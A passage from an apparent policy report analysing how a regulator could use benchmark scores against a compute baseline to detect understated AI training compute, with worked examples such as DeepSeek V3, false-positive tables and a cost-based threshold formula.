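All these estimates treat the yearly gain as the same for models of every size. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found evidence against that in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 that the eight-month halving time implies. The innovations they tested, by training small models with and without them, accounted for less than a factor of 10, and innovations known only from other studies added less than another factor of 10.

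They then compared the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with the LSTM, an older design, at a range of sizes. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach one level of error and 29 times less to reach a lower one, so its advantage grew with scale. Extrapolating to typical 2023 budgets of about 10^22 FLOP, they estimated that the switch to the Transformer alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352, and all the innovations together by a factor of 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that total came from two changes whose benefits grow with compute: the Transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between parameters and training text.

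When efficiency gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the model chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a developer that trains ever larger models of one modern design. The developer's efficiency appears to rise by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer. A regulator that kept an old design as its baseline would mistake growth in declared compute for growth in efficiency.

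A regulator also could not measure progress on small models and apply the result to large ones. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* found a gain of only 1.57 times a year in a controlled experiment at up to 10^19 FLOP, and lists small scale among the reasons that this is lower than 3 times a year. Mertens and colleagues' regressions provide weak evidence of the same pattern. Between the first and last periods, the larger half of the named developers' models gained 0.80 log-odds and the smaller half gained 0.26. Based on each half's own slope, those gains are equivalent to multiplying compute by about 51 and 1.7. However, the difference in log-odds is only about one standard error, and errors in the compute figures for large models may have inflated the 51.

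The experimental evidence has a weakness too, because the largest model that Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters, and the figures for 2023 budgets are extrapolated over several orders of magnitude. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also suggests that methods favoured large runs because developers were scaling up and looked for methods that would do so. Under a treaty that capped training compute, developers would have a reason to look for methods that suit small runs instead, so the baseline just below the cap might move faster than past experience suggests.

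### Reasoning models

Reasoning models complicate the comparison because their scores depend on the computation used in answering as well as in training. Scher compared two Alibaba models released about seven and a half months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, outscored Qwen2.5 72B despite taking about 7.8×10^23 FLOP to train, an eleventh as much. But it generated about 60 million tokens to complete the benchmark index, while the older model generated 8.5 million. Other improvements also contributed, since the two base models scored about the same when tested without reasoning.

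Limiting every model to the same number of tokens would not make such comparisons fair, because a token from a large model takes more computation. Producing one takes about two operations per active parameter:

answering compute ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens written

By this formula, which ignores the cost of reading the questions, the older model used 1.2×10^18 operations on the index. The newer one wrote seven times as much but used 3.6×10^17 operations, less than a third as many, because it has only about 3 billion active parameters. A regulator could fit a separate baseline for each level of answering compute, but developers would have to disclose their models' active parameter counts.

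The Epoch Capabilities Index doesn't adjust for how long a model thinks. When a model has been tested at several settings, the index uses its best result. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, has one overall score, although Epoch AI tested it with thinking budgets from zero to 120,000 tokens. This is reasonable for ranking products, but estimates of training compute based on the index would be too high for models that think for a long time.

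Reasoning also brought a sudden change. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, early reasoning models made gains on benchmarks such as GPQA and MATH equivalent to using about ten times the training compute. That is about what two years of progress at 3 times a year would give. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the top score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A regulator with separate baselines for the two kinds of model would therefore have to update them at different speeds.

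Most published estimates of training compute count only pre-training, so they omit the compute used for reasoning training. Scher believes that later training adds less than a tenth to the total for most models, but much more for some, such as xAI's Grok 4. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less total compute than GPT-4.5 by putting more effort into post-training a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

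A regulator has to count compute the same way for the baseline as for the declarations it checks. Suppose reinforcement learning doubles a model's total compute and the developer doesn't declare that training. The omission adds only 0.30 orders of magnitude to the residual, while the reasoning ability gained from the training might add a full order of magnitude against a baseline of ordinary models. The model would stand out, but so would every honestly declared reasoning model. Against a baseline of reasoning models, the omission would raise the residual by only 0.30, which is well within normal variation.

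### Missing compute figures for 2026

A regulator needs recent models with reliable compute figures to update its baseline, but almost no leading model has such a figure. Epoch AI's comparison of open and closed models includes 24 models released between January and May 2026, but it gives training compute for only one of them, Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Epoch AI puts that model at 5.8×10^24 FLOP and grades the figure only as "likely". GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have no figure. The figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4, two of the leading models of 2025, are graded only as "speculative".

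Kimi K2.5 scores 148 on the index, while GPT-5.5 Pro scores 159 and GPT-6 Astra, released later in the year, scores 166. A baseline built from public data would therefore not cover the most capable models of 2026. Extrapolating from an older baseline is also risky, because the compute used for frontier models has been growing fivefold a year and soon exceeds the fitted range. The regulator would have to rely on confidential declarations from the companies it is trying to check.

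### How far the baseline moves and how often to refit it

The table converts each estimate into a yearly shift in orders of magnitude. The last column shows how much time passes before an average new model appears to have used ten times its declared compute.

| Estimate | What it follows | Gain per year | Yearly shift (orders of magnitude) | Months until the shift reaches tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
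| *pretraining progress is mostly data* | Public recipes and data, small scale | 1.57 times | 0.20 | 61 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Error in predicting text, 2012–2023 | 3 times | 0.48 | 25 |
| Mertens and colleagues | Average model on MMLU-Pro | 3.5 times | 0.54 | 22 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Models that set capability records | 6 times | 0.78 | 15 |
| The same study, compute within √2 | Best models at fixed compute | 11 times | 1.03 | 12 |
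| MIRI, median | Least compute to reach a score | 16 times | 1.20 | 10 |
| MIRI, weighted average | Least compute to reach a score | 57 times | 1.76 | 7 |

For a baseline of average models, a 3- to 6-fold efficiency gain per year seems the most reasonable range, though it could be too low for reasoning models. At 6-fold, the yearly shift is about equal to the total spread of 0.77. At that rate, a baseline one year out of date would make an average model with fully declared training look more capable than five-sixths of its peers, and so increase false positives.

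Frequent refitting is not enough if the data are old. Suppose a regulator fits the baseline to the past year's models and uses it for six months. By the end, those models are on average a year old, and if efficiency rises sixfold each year, the baseline is 0.78 too low. Using only the latest models makes the data more recent but leaves a smaller sample. If ten suitable models appear each year, a six-month window contains five, and chance alone would typically put the baseline off by 0.77/√5, or 0.34.

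A better approach is to keep the older models and include release date in the regression, so that the baseline rises between refits. The error then depends only on how wrong the assumed rate is. If the regulator assumes that efficiency triples each year and it actually grows sixfold, the baseline falls behind by 0.30 a year instead of 0.78. To keep that error below 0.2, the regulator could use the baseline for no more than about eight months past the average date of its data.

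Progress also comes in jumps, which a steady yearly correction will miss. Ho and colleagues found that the growth of frontier capability roughly doubled in spring 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. In tests on simulated data, their method usually detected a doubling within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that contained none. A regulator could use a signal like this as a reason to look for a new training method that many developers have adopted, but should not raise the baseline on that signal alone.

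### False declarations in the baseline

Each refit also includes any false declarations among the newest models. Suppose some of the models in the baseline used ten times their declared compute, and that understating compute is unrelated to skill. The true spread is 0.77, and the regulator sets its threshold two spreads above the baseline.

| Share of models understated tenfold | Rise in the baseline | Apparent spread | Threshold above the true baseline |
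|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.77 | 35 times |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.83 | 57 times |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.90 | 124 times |

The false declarations move the threshold by raising the average and by making honestly declared models look more varied than they are. Fitting the baseline to the median instead of the average would hardly help. When the compute of 10% of models is understated, the median still rises by 0.08, because a tenfold understatement is not extreme when honestly declared models differ so much.

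Gradual understatement would be even harder to notice. If methods improved threefold a year while developers' average understatement doubled each year, the regulator would measure a sixfold gain each year. That is well within the range of published estimates, so the regulator would probably accept it as ordinary progress.

The most direct protection is to fit the baseline only to models whose compute the regulator has confirmed. The regulator could then check whether unconfirmed models score higher as a group. But with a spread of 0.77, detecting an average difference of 0.30 at two standard errors would take about 53 independent models in each group, far more large models than developers train in a year. Even a real difference might only mean that the developers of the unconfirmed models are better at training.

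Leaving flagged models out of the refit prevents false declarations from raising the baseline, but leaving them out permanently would make it too low. Honest developers with the best new methods are among the most likely to be flagged, and without their models the baseline would lag further behind each year. The regulator would need to restore each model once an investigation had confirmed its declared compute, so slow investigations would also make the baseline out of date.

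## How many past models each threshold would have flagged

If a regulator had compared every past model with an up-to-date baseline and investigated those whose scores implied more than ten times their declared compute, it would have investigated about one in ten of the models with correctly declared compute. With a threshold of 100 times, the rate would have been about one in 200. Both rates assume a spread of 0.77 and residuals that follow a bell curve, and both would have at least doubled with a baseline a year out of date. A tenfold threshold would probably have flagged DeepSeek V3, whose declared compute many people doubted in early 2025.

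### Flags per 100 correctly declared models

A tenfold threshold is 1 order of magnitude above the baseline. Dividing that by the spread of 0.77 orders of magnitude puts the threshold 1.30 standard deviations above the baseline. In a bell curve, 9.7% of cases lie above that point, so the threshold flags about 10 in every 100 models with no undeclared training. The table repeats the calculation for other thresholds and spreads.

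| Threshold | Orders of magnitude | Flags per 100, spread 0.63 | Flags per 100, spread 0.77 | Flags per 100, spread 1.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 0.48 | 22 | 27 | 36 |
| 10 times | 1.00 | 6 | 10 | 22 |
| 30 times | 1.48 | 1 | 3 | 13 |
| 100 times | 2.00 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 6 |

The 0.63 column applies only if the regulator can safely allow for each developer's usual efficiency. The 1.30 column uses the flatter slope that Mertens and colleagues found among larger models. Errors in the compute figures probably exaggerate that spread. But if even half of the difference between 0.77 and 1.30 is real, a threshold of 30 times would flag about 8 honest large models in 100 instead of 3.

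Mertens and colleagues studied ten developers individually, with 122 models between them. Based on the 0.77 column, a threshold of 3 times would be expected to flag about 33 of those models, 10 times about 12, 30 times about 3, and 100 times fewer than one.

Counts from a public leaderboard are lower than the table's estimates. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, the MMLU-Pro boundary at 10^24 FLOP was equivalent to a median model with about eight times the compute. A bell curve with a spread of 0.77 puts 12% of models above eight times the baseline. The study reports that the share of later models above its MMLU-Pro boundaries was within two percentage points of the intended 2%, and the unsigned reanalysis of its data puts the share at about 0.6%. But many leaderboard entries are versions of the same few base models, so the table is probably the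 better guide for new models from large companies.

### Why real tails are probably fatter

A bell curve probably predicts too few flags at the highest thresholds, because a regulator examines a mixture of models. Some companies follow similar recipes and get similar results, while others prune, distil or specialise their models and get very different ones. Suppose four-fifths of models have a spread of 0.6 and the rest have a spread of 1.23. The overall spread is still 0.77, but a threshold of 100 times flags 1.1 honest models in 100, about twice as many as the bell curve predicts. A threshold of 300 times flags about seven times as many. At 10 times, the mixture produces slightly fewer flags, 8 in 100 instead of 10. Fat tails therefore matter most to a regulator that sets a high threshold to avoid almost all false positives.

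Training aimed at a single test can put a model's score far above the average. Benchmaxx, a fine-tuned Llama model, scored 48% on MATH Level 5, while the next best version of the same base model scored 8%, a gap of 2.4 log-odds. If log-odds on that test rose with compute as steeply as on MMLU-Pro, this gap would equal the gain from about 1,000 times as much compute. In a bell curve with a spread of 0.77, only one model in 20,000 would be as far above the average as Benchmaxx.

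Leaked test questions could have the same effect, but there is only weak evidence that leaks are common among leading models. Hanlin Zhang's team used 90 results to test whether models released after the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, did better on it than their scores on an older set of problems predicted. These models did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15), so a modest effect remains possible.

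Hanlin Zhang's team also observed that broadly useful improvements in methods typically appear in several independently made versions of a base model. A regulator could apply this to a flagged model by waiting a few months and checking whether other developers' models reach the same score with similar compute. If they do, the flag was probably false. However, waiting would be risky if the flagged model were dangerous.

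### Flags from an old baseline

To flag 5% of honest models, a regulator would set the threshold 1.645 standard deviations above the baseline. With a standard deviation of 0.77 orders of magnitude, that is 1.27 orders of magnitude, or about 18 times the declared compute. As training methods improve, the average new model moves closer to this fixed threshold. If efficiency improves sixfold per year, the average rises by 0.78 orders of magnitude in the first year, leaving it 0.49 below the threshold. That gap is 0.64 standard deviations, so the threshold would then flag 26% of honest models.

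| Age of baseline | Flagged if efficiency grows 3 times a year | Flagged at 6 times a year | Flagged at 16 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to date | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Six months | 9% | 13% | 19% |
| One year | 15% | 26% | 47% |
| Two years | 34% | 65% | 93% |

The last column is a worst case, based on Aaron Scher's median catch-up rate. Even at the two slower rates, a regulator that didn't update its baseline for a year would get three to five times as many false positives as it planned for.

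The regulator could keep the rate at 5% by raising the threshold instead of refitting the baseline. After a year, the threshold would have to be about 55 times if efficiency had tripled and about 110 times if it had grown sixfold. This works only if the regulator knows how quickly efficiency has grown, and measuring that requires nearly the same data as refitting the baseline.

### Five real models

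Mertens and colleagues report both compute and MMLU-Pro scores for five individual models, so we can use their regression to check which thresholds each would have crossed. For each model, the baseline in the next table is the score the regression predicts for an average model released in the same period by the ten named developers, with each developer weighted equally. Scores are corrected for guessing.

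| Model | Compute (FLOP) | Score | Compute-equivalent | Highest threshold crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Flan-UL2 | 1.3×10^23 | 16.6% | 3.4 times | 3 times |
| Meta Llama 2 70B | 7.9×10^23 | 30.2% | 5.1 times | 3 times |
| Nvidia Minitron 4B | 2.5×10^21 | 18.0% | 30 times | 10 times, and nearly 30 |
| DeepSeek V3, the study's compute figure | 6.3×10^25 | 73.2% | 1.9 times | None |
| DeepSeek V3, declared compute | 3.3×10^24 | 73.2% | 36 times | 30 times |
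| OpenAI GPT-4.5, the study's compute figure | 4×10^27 | 84.6% | 0.2 times | None |
| OpenAI GPT-4.5, compute estimated from hardware | 1.2×10^26 to 5.7×10^26 | 84.6% | 1.6 to 7.5 times | None or 3 times |

We can't estimate a false positive rate from the five models, because the study singled them out for having the highest scores or for reaching 15% with the least compute. But they do show that the compute figure we use can change whether a model looks suspicious. DeepSeek V3 looks ordinary with the study's figure, which is probably far too high. With the declared figure, it looks as if DeepSeek used 36 times as much compute as it declared.

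The exact factor is uncertain. When Mertens and colleagues fitted the regression only to the ten named developers, the factor was 18 instead of 36, though both are above a tenfold threshold. With a baseline from the study's first period, which ended 15 months before DeepSeek V3 came out, the factor rises from 36 to about 270.

### Microsoft and Nvidia

Microsoft and Nvidia have unusually large developer effects in the regression, equivalent to about 61 times the compute. If a regulator had fitted its baseline to small developers, nearly nine in ten of the two companies' models would have crossed a tenfold threshold, assuming a spread of 0.63 among each company's models.

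A baseline fitted to all ten named developers would lead to fewer flags, because most of the ten do better than small developers. Against that baseline, the advantage of Microsoft and Nvidia shrinks to about 5 times, and a tenfold threshold would flag about a third of their models. It would flag only about one in 300 of DeepSeek's, if DeepSeek's developer effect of 2.3 times is correct. Even if all three companies were honest, nearly all the investigations would therefore fall on the ones with better methods.

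Nvidia's advantage comes from small models. When Mertens and colleagues analysed the larger half of the named developers' models separately, Nvidia did worse for its compute than any of the other nine. The way Nvidia made Minitron 4B may explain the small models' advantage. The model's compute figure implies only about 105 billion training tokens, far too few to train a competitive model from scratch. Nvidia instead pruned a 15-billion-parameter model, Nemotron-4 15B, by removing the parts that contributed least, and then trained the smaller model to imitate the original.

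Nvidia trained the original model on 8 trillion tokens, using about 7.2×10^23 FLOP, nearly 300 times the compute counted for Minitron. Including that compute moves Minitron from 30 times above the baseline to 10 times below it. A regulator could therefore have cleared this flag by asking what model Nvidia had started from. Counting all of the original's compute toward Minitron is harsh, though, because Nvidia could make several small models from the same large one.

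Microsoft's advantage probably has more to do with training text. Microsoft says openly that it trains its Phi models heavily on synthetic data, text written by other models, including OpenAI's. Much of this text resembles textbooks and exercises, so it should help on a test such as MMLU-Pro more than ordinary web pages would. Denain lists Phi-4 among the recent models that outperform older ones of equal compute, and credits progress in training methods. The use of synthetic data fits that explanation, because better data is one way methods have improved.

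Neither explanation involves a false declaration, but the regression cannot distinguish the synthetic data Microsoft acknowledged using from text written by a model that a developer trained in secret.

### The doubts about DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released V3 in December 2024 and described its training in unusual detail. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens using 2,048 H800 chips, and the full training took 2.788 million chip-hours. The report puts the cost at $5.576 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour and excluding earlier research and test runs.

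Public doubts followed in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that roughly matched OpenAI's o1. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, said his understanding was that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s, which it could not discuss because US export controls barred them from China. Elon Musk replied "Obviously" (Fortune, 2025). Neither offered evidence about the V3 training run.

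Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) made the hardware claim more carefully in *DeepSeek Debates*. They believed DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, but that only about 10,000 were H100s and another 10,000 H800s. They estimated total server spending at about $1.6 billion. They accepted the widely quoted $6 million as the chip cost of V3's pre-training run, but not as the cost of developing the model. DeepSeek had said that the figure left out research, so they disagreed mostly with how the press had used it.

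If DeepSeek owned 20,000 H800s and H100s, it could have trained a model with ten times V3's declared compute in about eight weeks, at the efficiency it achieved with V3. But companies also use their chips for experiments and for serving customers, so the number of chips a company owns is weak evidence of how much compute it used to train any one model.

Epoch AI examined the declared compute more directly. V3 has 37 billion active parameters, so training it on 14.8 trillion tokens would take about 3.3×10^24 FLOP. Given the declared chips and running time, DeepSeek would have used about 23% of the hardware's peak speed, which is low but plausible for a model of this design. Epoch AI found no evidence of under-reporting. It noted that people doubted the declared compute partly because V3 performed much better than models trained with similar resources. Meta's Llama 3 70B, for example, took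 about twice as much compute and did significantly worse. Epoch AI attributed the difference to better methods, several of which DeepSeek had already published.

These doubters inferred hidden compute from benchmark scores, without a fitted baseline or an agreed threshold. A formal test would also have flagged V3 as unusual, but it would not have shown whether the cause was hidden compute or better methods. The evidence on that question came from the model's design and the training records.

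A separate calculation in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) supports the declaration. It applies general formulas to V3's published size and predicts 2.9×10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to what DeepSeek reported. But it assumes a typical ratio of training text to parameters, and Epoch AI's calculation relies on DeepSeek's reported token count. Both calculations therefore show that the declaration is consistent and realistic, but not that it is true.

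The published model limits how far DeepSeek could have understated V3's own training compute. Anyone can download V3 and count its parameters, so DeepSeek could have hidden a tenfold difference only by understating the amount of training text. V3 would have had to train on 148 trillion tokens, more than eight times what Alibaba reported for Qwen2.5. DeepSeek would also have had to lie about its chip-hours, because the declared chip-hours could have supplied at most about 4.4 times the declared compute, even at the hardware's peak speed. These checks would not reveal a secret teacher model, because it would not affect V3's size or running time.

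### The distillation accusations

Soon after R1's release, OpenAI began privately raising concerns that DeepSeek was training on the outputs of American models, according to Taipei Times (2026). Patel and colleagues also thought some of DeepSeek's training data came from OpenAI's models.

DeepSeek denied doing this deliberately. In an appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's researchers write that they trained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books. They acknowledge that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly. They also told *Nature*'s referees that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples.

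Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* quotes two outside researchers on the denial. Huan Sun of Ohio State University found it as convincing as a publication could make it. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who had refereed the paper, couldn't be completely sure, but thought other laboratories' attempts to replicate R1 showed that DeepSeek's method probably worked well enough without OpenAI's examples. Hanlin Zhang's team associates this kind of independent reproduction with a real improvement.

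The accusations grew in 2026. In a memo of 12 February to a committee of the US House of Representatives, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American companies' work and said it had detected new methods of evading its defences. Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers:

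| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, rewording of politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Use of tools, programming, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Programming and use of tools |

In April, Yusuf Mahmood told the same House committee in written testimony that Google and xAI had made similar accusations against Chinese companies. ASIS International reported that science adviser Michael Kratsios warned in a White House memo that distillation lets foreign companies release products that seem comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost.

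Anthropic's figures suggest that distillation could explain only part of DeepSeek's performance. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are fewer than a fifth of the roughly 800,000 examples it used in one late stage of R1's training. That many exchanges could noticeably improve a particular skill, but they could not replace pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens. Anthropic also doesn't say which DeepSeek models the exchanges helped to train, so they may not have been used for V3 or R1. Distillation could plausibly have had a much larger effect for MiniMax, which had nearly 90 times as many exchanges.

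The accusers compete with these companies, and Anthropic's post gives totals and examples, not the underlying records. But its evidence is more specific than a benchmark score. Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses, data attached to the requests, the infrastructure behind them and, in some cases, corroboration from other firms. It also says it traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers and detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. A regulator investigating whether a model was trained on a teacher model's outputs could reasonably ask for this kind of evidence from companies that sell access to large models.

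Even if all the distillation accusations against DeepSeek are true, they don't make its compute declaration false, because rules that count only a model's own training would not require DeepSeek to add the compute behind Claude or GPT-4. If the declared 3.3×10^24 FLOP is correct, a flag on V3 would have been a false positive.

### Too few confirmed cases to measure misses

The false-positive rates in this history depend on past declarations having been true, but a few false ones would not change the rates much. Suppose 5 of every 100 developers had understated their compute tenfold and half of their models had crossed a tenfold threshold. A regulator that believed every declaration would have counted 11.7 false positives per 100 models, when the true rate among honest developers was 9.7%. Widespread concealment would matter more, because it would also distort the baseline.

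Misses are much harder to measure. To find out how many undeclared training runs a threshold would have missed, a regulator needs models known to have come from such runs, and the public record contains almost no confirmed cases. The doubts about DeepSeek V3 never led to a confirmed case. Even a handful of cases would not be enough. If a threshold had caught all of three confirmed violations, its true detection rate could still be as low as 37%, at 95% confidence.

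R1 comes closest to a real example of undisclosed compute. DeepSeek published no cost for R1's additional training until September 2025, eight months after the release, although no rule required it to publish one. Epoch AI had estimated the cost at about $1 million, but DeepSeek reported $294,000. Epoch AI also estimated that the main round of reinforcement learning used 6.1×10^23 FLOP, less than a fifth of V3's pre-training compute. Adding that share of compute to an ordinary model would raise its expected score by the equivalent of less than 0.1 orders of magnitude of compute, which no threshold could detect. R1's reasoning gains were far larger, so a flag would have reflected how DeepSeek trained the model more than how much compute it had not disclosed.

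A regulator could instead create test cases by taking models whose compute it had confirmed, dividing the figures by ten and counting how many models its threshold flagged. This would measure how often the method catches a simple understatement when the developer releases the model at full strength, but not how often it catches a developer that weakens its model on known tests or distils it from a secret teacher model. To measure that, the regulator could commission teams to train models with compute budgets known only to the teams, let some of them hide what they had done, and ask its evaluators to identify the false declarations. This trial would be affordable with small models, but its results might not hold for models near the legal thresholds.

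## Weighing false accusations against missed training runs

A threshold that flags 5% of honestly declared models catches only about 36% of models trained with ten times their declared compute. If developers understate compute by that much for one model in 100, about 93 of every 100 flagged models will have been declared honestly. A higher threshold makes each flag more likely to be correct but misses more violations. The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does and on what the regulator does after a flag.

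### The chance of catching an understatement

When a developer uses k times the compute it declares, the regulator compares the model's score with a baseline for too little compute. This makes the model's residual log₁₀(k) higher than it would be with an honest declaration, so a tenfold understatement adds 1 order of magnitude.

The calculations that follow are illustrations, not published estimates. They assume a spread of 0.77, residuals that follow a bell curve, an up-to-date baseline and a developer that releases its model at full strength. For a tenfold understatement and a threshold that flags 5% of honest models, the steps are:

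| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 1.645 × 0.77 | 1.27 orders of magnitude, or 18 times |
| Shift caused by the understatement | log₁₀(10) | 1.00 |
| Distance still to cover | 1.27 − 1.00 | 0.27 |
| Distance in standard deviations | 0.27 / 0.77 | 0.35 |
| Share of a bell curve above that point | | 36% |

Other understatements work the same way:

| Compute used, relative to declaration | Caught when 5% of honest models are flagged (18 times) | Caught when 1% are flagged (62 times) |
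|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 15% | 4% |
| 10 times | 36% | 15% |
| 100 times | 83% | 61% |

The method works well only when developers understate their training compute by a very large factor, and a developer avoiding the EU's duties may not need to do that. It could train a model with 2.5×10^25 FLOP and declare slightly less than 10^25. The 5% threshold would catch about 13% of such cases.

American officials once graded arms-control monitoring by its detection probability alone. O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, describes a 1979 scale on which 90% or more counted as "high confidence" and 10% to 50% as "low". O'Neill objects to the scale because an inspector who always announces a violation would score perfectly. A detection probability means little without the false-positive rate.

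### How many flags are true

Take 10,000 models, 100 of them understated tenfold. The 5% threshold flags about 36 of the 100 and 495 of the 9,900 honest models, so about 7% of flags are true. The 1% threshold flags 15 and 99, and about 13% are true. The result depends heavily on the base rate:

| Share of models understated tenfold | True flags, 5% threshold | True flags, 1% threshold |
|---|---|---|
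| 1 in 1,000 | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 7% | 13% |
| 1 in 10 | 45% | 63% |

Nobody knows which row applies, since the public record contains almost no confirmed violations.

Real regulators would examine far fewer than 10,000 models. If they examined 50 a year and the base rate of violations was 1%, the 5% threshold would produce two or three false positives a year and catch a violation about once every five and a half years. The 1% threshold would produce one false positive every two years and catch a violation about once every 13 years. With either threshold, the staff would go years without learning whether the system worked.

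Even the improvement from 7% to 13% may not be real, because it assumes that residuals follow a bell curve. If they instead follow the fatter-tailed mix of ordinary and unusual models from the previous section, which has the same overall spread, about 7% of flags are true at a threshold of 18 times and about 8% at 62 times. Very high residuals then come mostly from the unusual models, whether or not their developers declared all their training, so a stricter threshold misses more undeclared training while making each flag only slightly more likely to be true.

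### What each error costs

A false positive triggers an investigation, which takes up the time of the regulator's few specialists and the developer's engineers. Exposing secrets may do more harm. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. Inspectors checking a run could learn how fast a country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national-security work and how a leading laboratory organises its training. A rival state would value that information even if the declaration was true, and the accused state might suspect that the accusation had been made to obtain it. A mistaken public accusation would also damage relations between the two governments, and with them the agreement.

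False positives also fall mostly on the developers with the best methods. Investigating developers for each good idea penalizes innovation, and the companies that Mertens and colleagues found most efficient would be penalized repeatedly. Finally, a regulator that has investigated 13 or 14 false flags for every true one may stop taking flags seriously.

Missing a training run leaves a powerful model without the evaluations, security measures or limits that the rules require. If the model is dangerous, it could do more harm than any number of investigations would. If it isn't, the harm is mostly to the agreement, because parties that later learn of the violation have less reason to keep their own promises.

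When setting a threshold, the only harm from a missed run that matters is the harm a flag could still prevent. Benchmark scores are available only after training, and usually after release. Daley warns that a system that finds a prohibited run only after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". An investigation can still force a company to evaluate a commercial model or withdraw it from sale, but it can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

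Technical methods cannot settle how these harms compare. Daley argues that evidence limits the plausible range and political actors choose within it, as when the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over the number of yearly test-ban inspections in 1963.

### The threshold with the lowest expected cost

Once someone has put a value on the two errors, the best threshold follows from a formula. Let F be the cost of a false positive, M the cost of a miss, p the base rate and t the threshold in orders of magnitude. The expected cost per model is

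F × (1 − p) × P(honest model above t) + M × p × P(understated model below t)

Raising t slightly avoids some false positives and adds some misses. The cost is lowest where the two effects cancel:

F × (1 − p) × h(t) = M × p × h(t − log₁₀ k)

where h is the height of the bell curve. Taking logarithms and solving for t gives

t = log₁₀(k)/2 + (spread² / log₁₀ k) × ln[ F(1 − p) / (M p) ]

The first term is the midpoint between models with accurately declared compute and models with understated compute. The second raises the threshold when accurate declarations are common or false accusations are very harmful, and lowers it when missed training runs are very harmful.

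For a tenfold understatement, a base rate of 1% and a miss 20 times as bad as a false positive, the best threshold is t = 0.5 + 0.593 × ln(99/20) = 1.45, or about 28 times the declared compute. If a miss is 100 times as bad, the best threshold falls to about 3 times the declared compute. The last column of the table compares the expected loss with that of the better of two simple policies, investigating nobody and investigating everybody. This comparison assumes that an investigation always uncovers a violation if there is one.

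| Cost of a miss / cost of a false positive | Best threshold | Honest models flagged | Tenfold understatements caught | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 190 times | 0.2% | 5% | 2% |
| 20 | 28 times | 3% | 28% | 13% |
| 100 | 3 times | 26% | 74% | 48% |
| 1,000 | 0.13 times | 87% | 99% | 5% |

Benchmark scores help the regulator most when investigating every model and investigating none would be about equally good choices. At this base rate, that happens when a miss does about 100 times as much harm as a false positive. If a miss would be catastrophic, the regulator should investigate nearly every model, including those that score below the baseline. It gains almost nothing from looking at scores if misses do little harm.

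The formula's inputs are imprecise, and the best threshold is sensitive to them. Doubling the weight on a miss lowers the threshold by a factor of 2.6. If a miss is weighted 20 times as heavily as a false positive, raising the base rate from 1% to 10% lowers the threshold from 28 times to about 1. The threshold also depends on the size of the understatement. For threefold understatements at the original weights, it is about 170 times, which would catch roughly 1% of them. In effect, the formula implies that the regulator should not use benchmark scores to look for understatements this small.

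Narrowing the spread would help most. The next table keeps a tenfold understatement, a 1% base rate and a 20-to-1 weighting of the two errors.

| Spread | Where it comes from | Best threshold | Honest models flagged | Tenfold understatements caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | Epoch AI's test on efficient models, many benchmarks | 6 times | 3% | 68% |
| 0.63 | Differences between developers safely removed | 14 times | 4% | 42% |
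| 0.77 | Differences between developers included | 28 times | 3% | 28% |
| 1.30 | Flatter slope among larger models | 1,600 times | 0.7% | 5% |

Going from 0.77 to 0.43 more than doubles the share of violations caught, while the burden on honest developers stays about the same. But if the last row describes the largest models, which are the reason compute rules exist, their scores are almost useless as evidence.

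O'Neill's rule for when one government should accuse another gives the same threshold. It compares the expected value of accusing with that of staying silent, given the probability that the other side has cheated, and favours an accusation when that probability exceeds F/(F + M). If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false positive, the cut-off is 1/21, or just under 5%. A model exactly at the 28-times threshold therefore has about a 95% chance of involving no undeclared training. A 5% chance of cheating is reasonable grounds for asking a question, but few governments could defend an accusation based on it.

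### Asking for documents first

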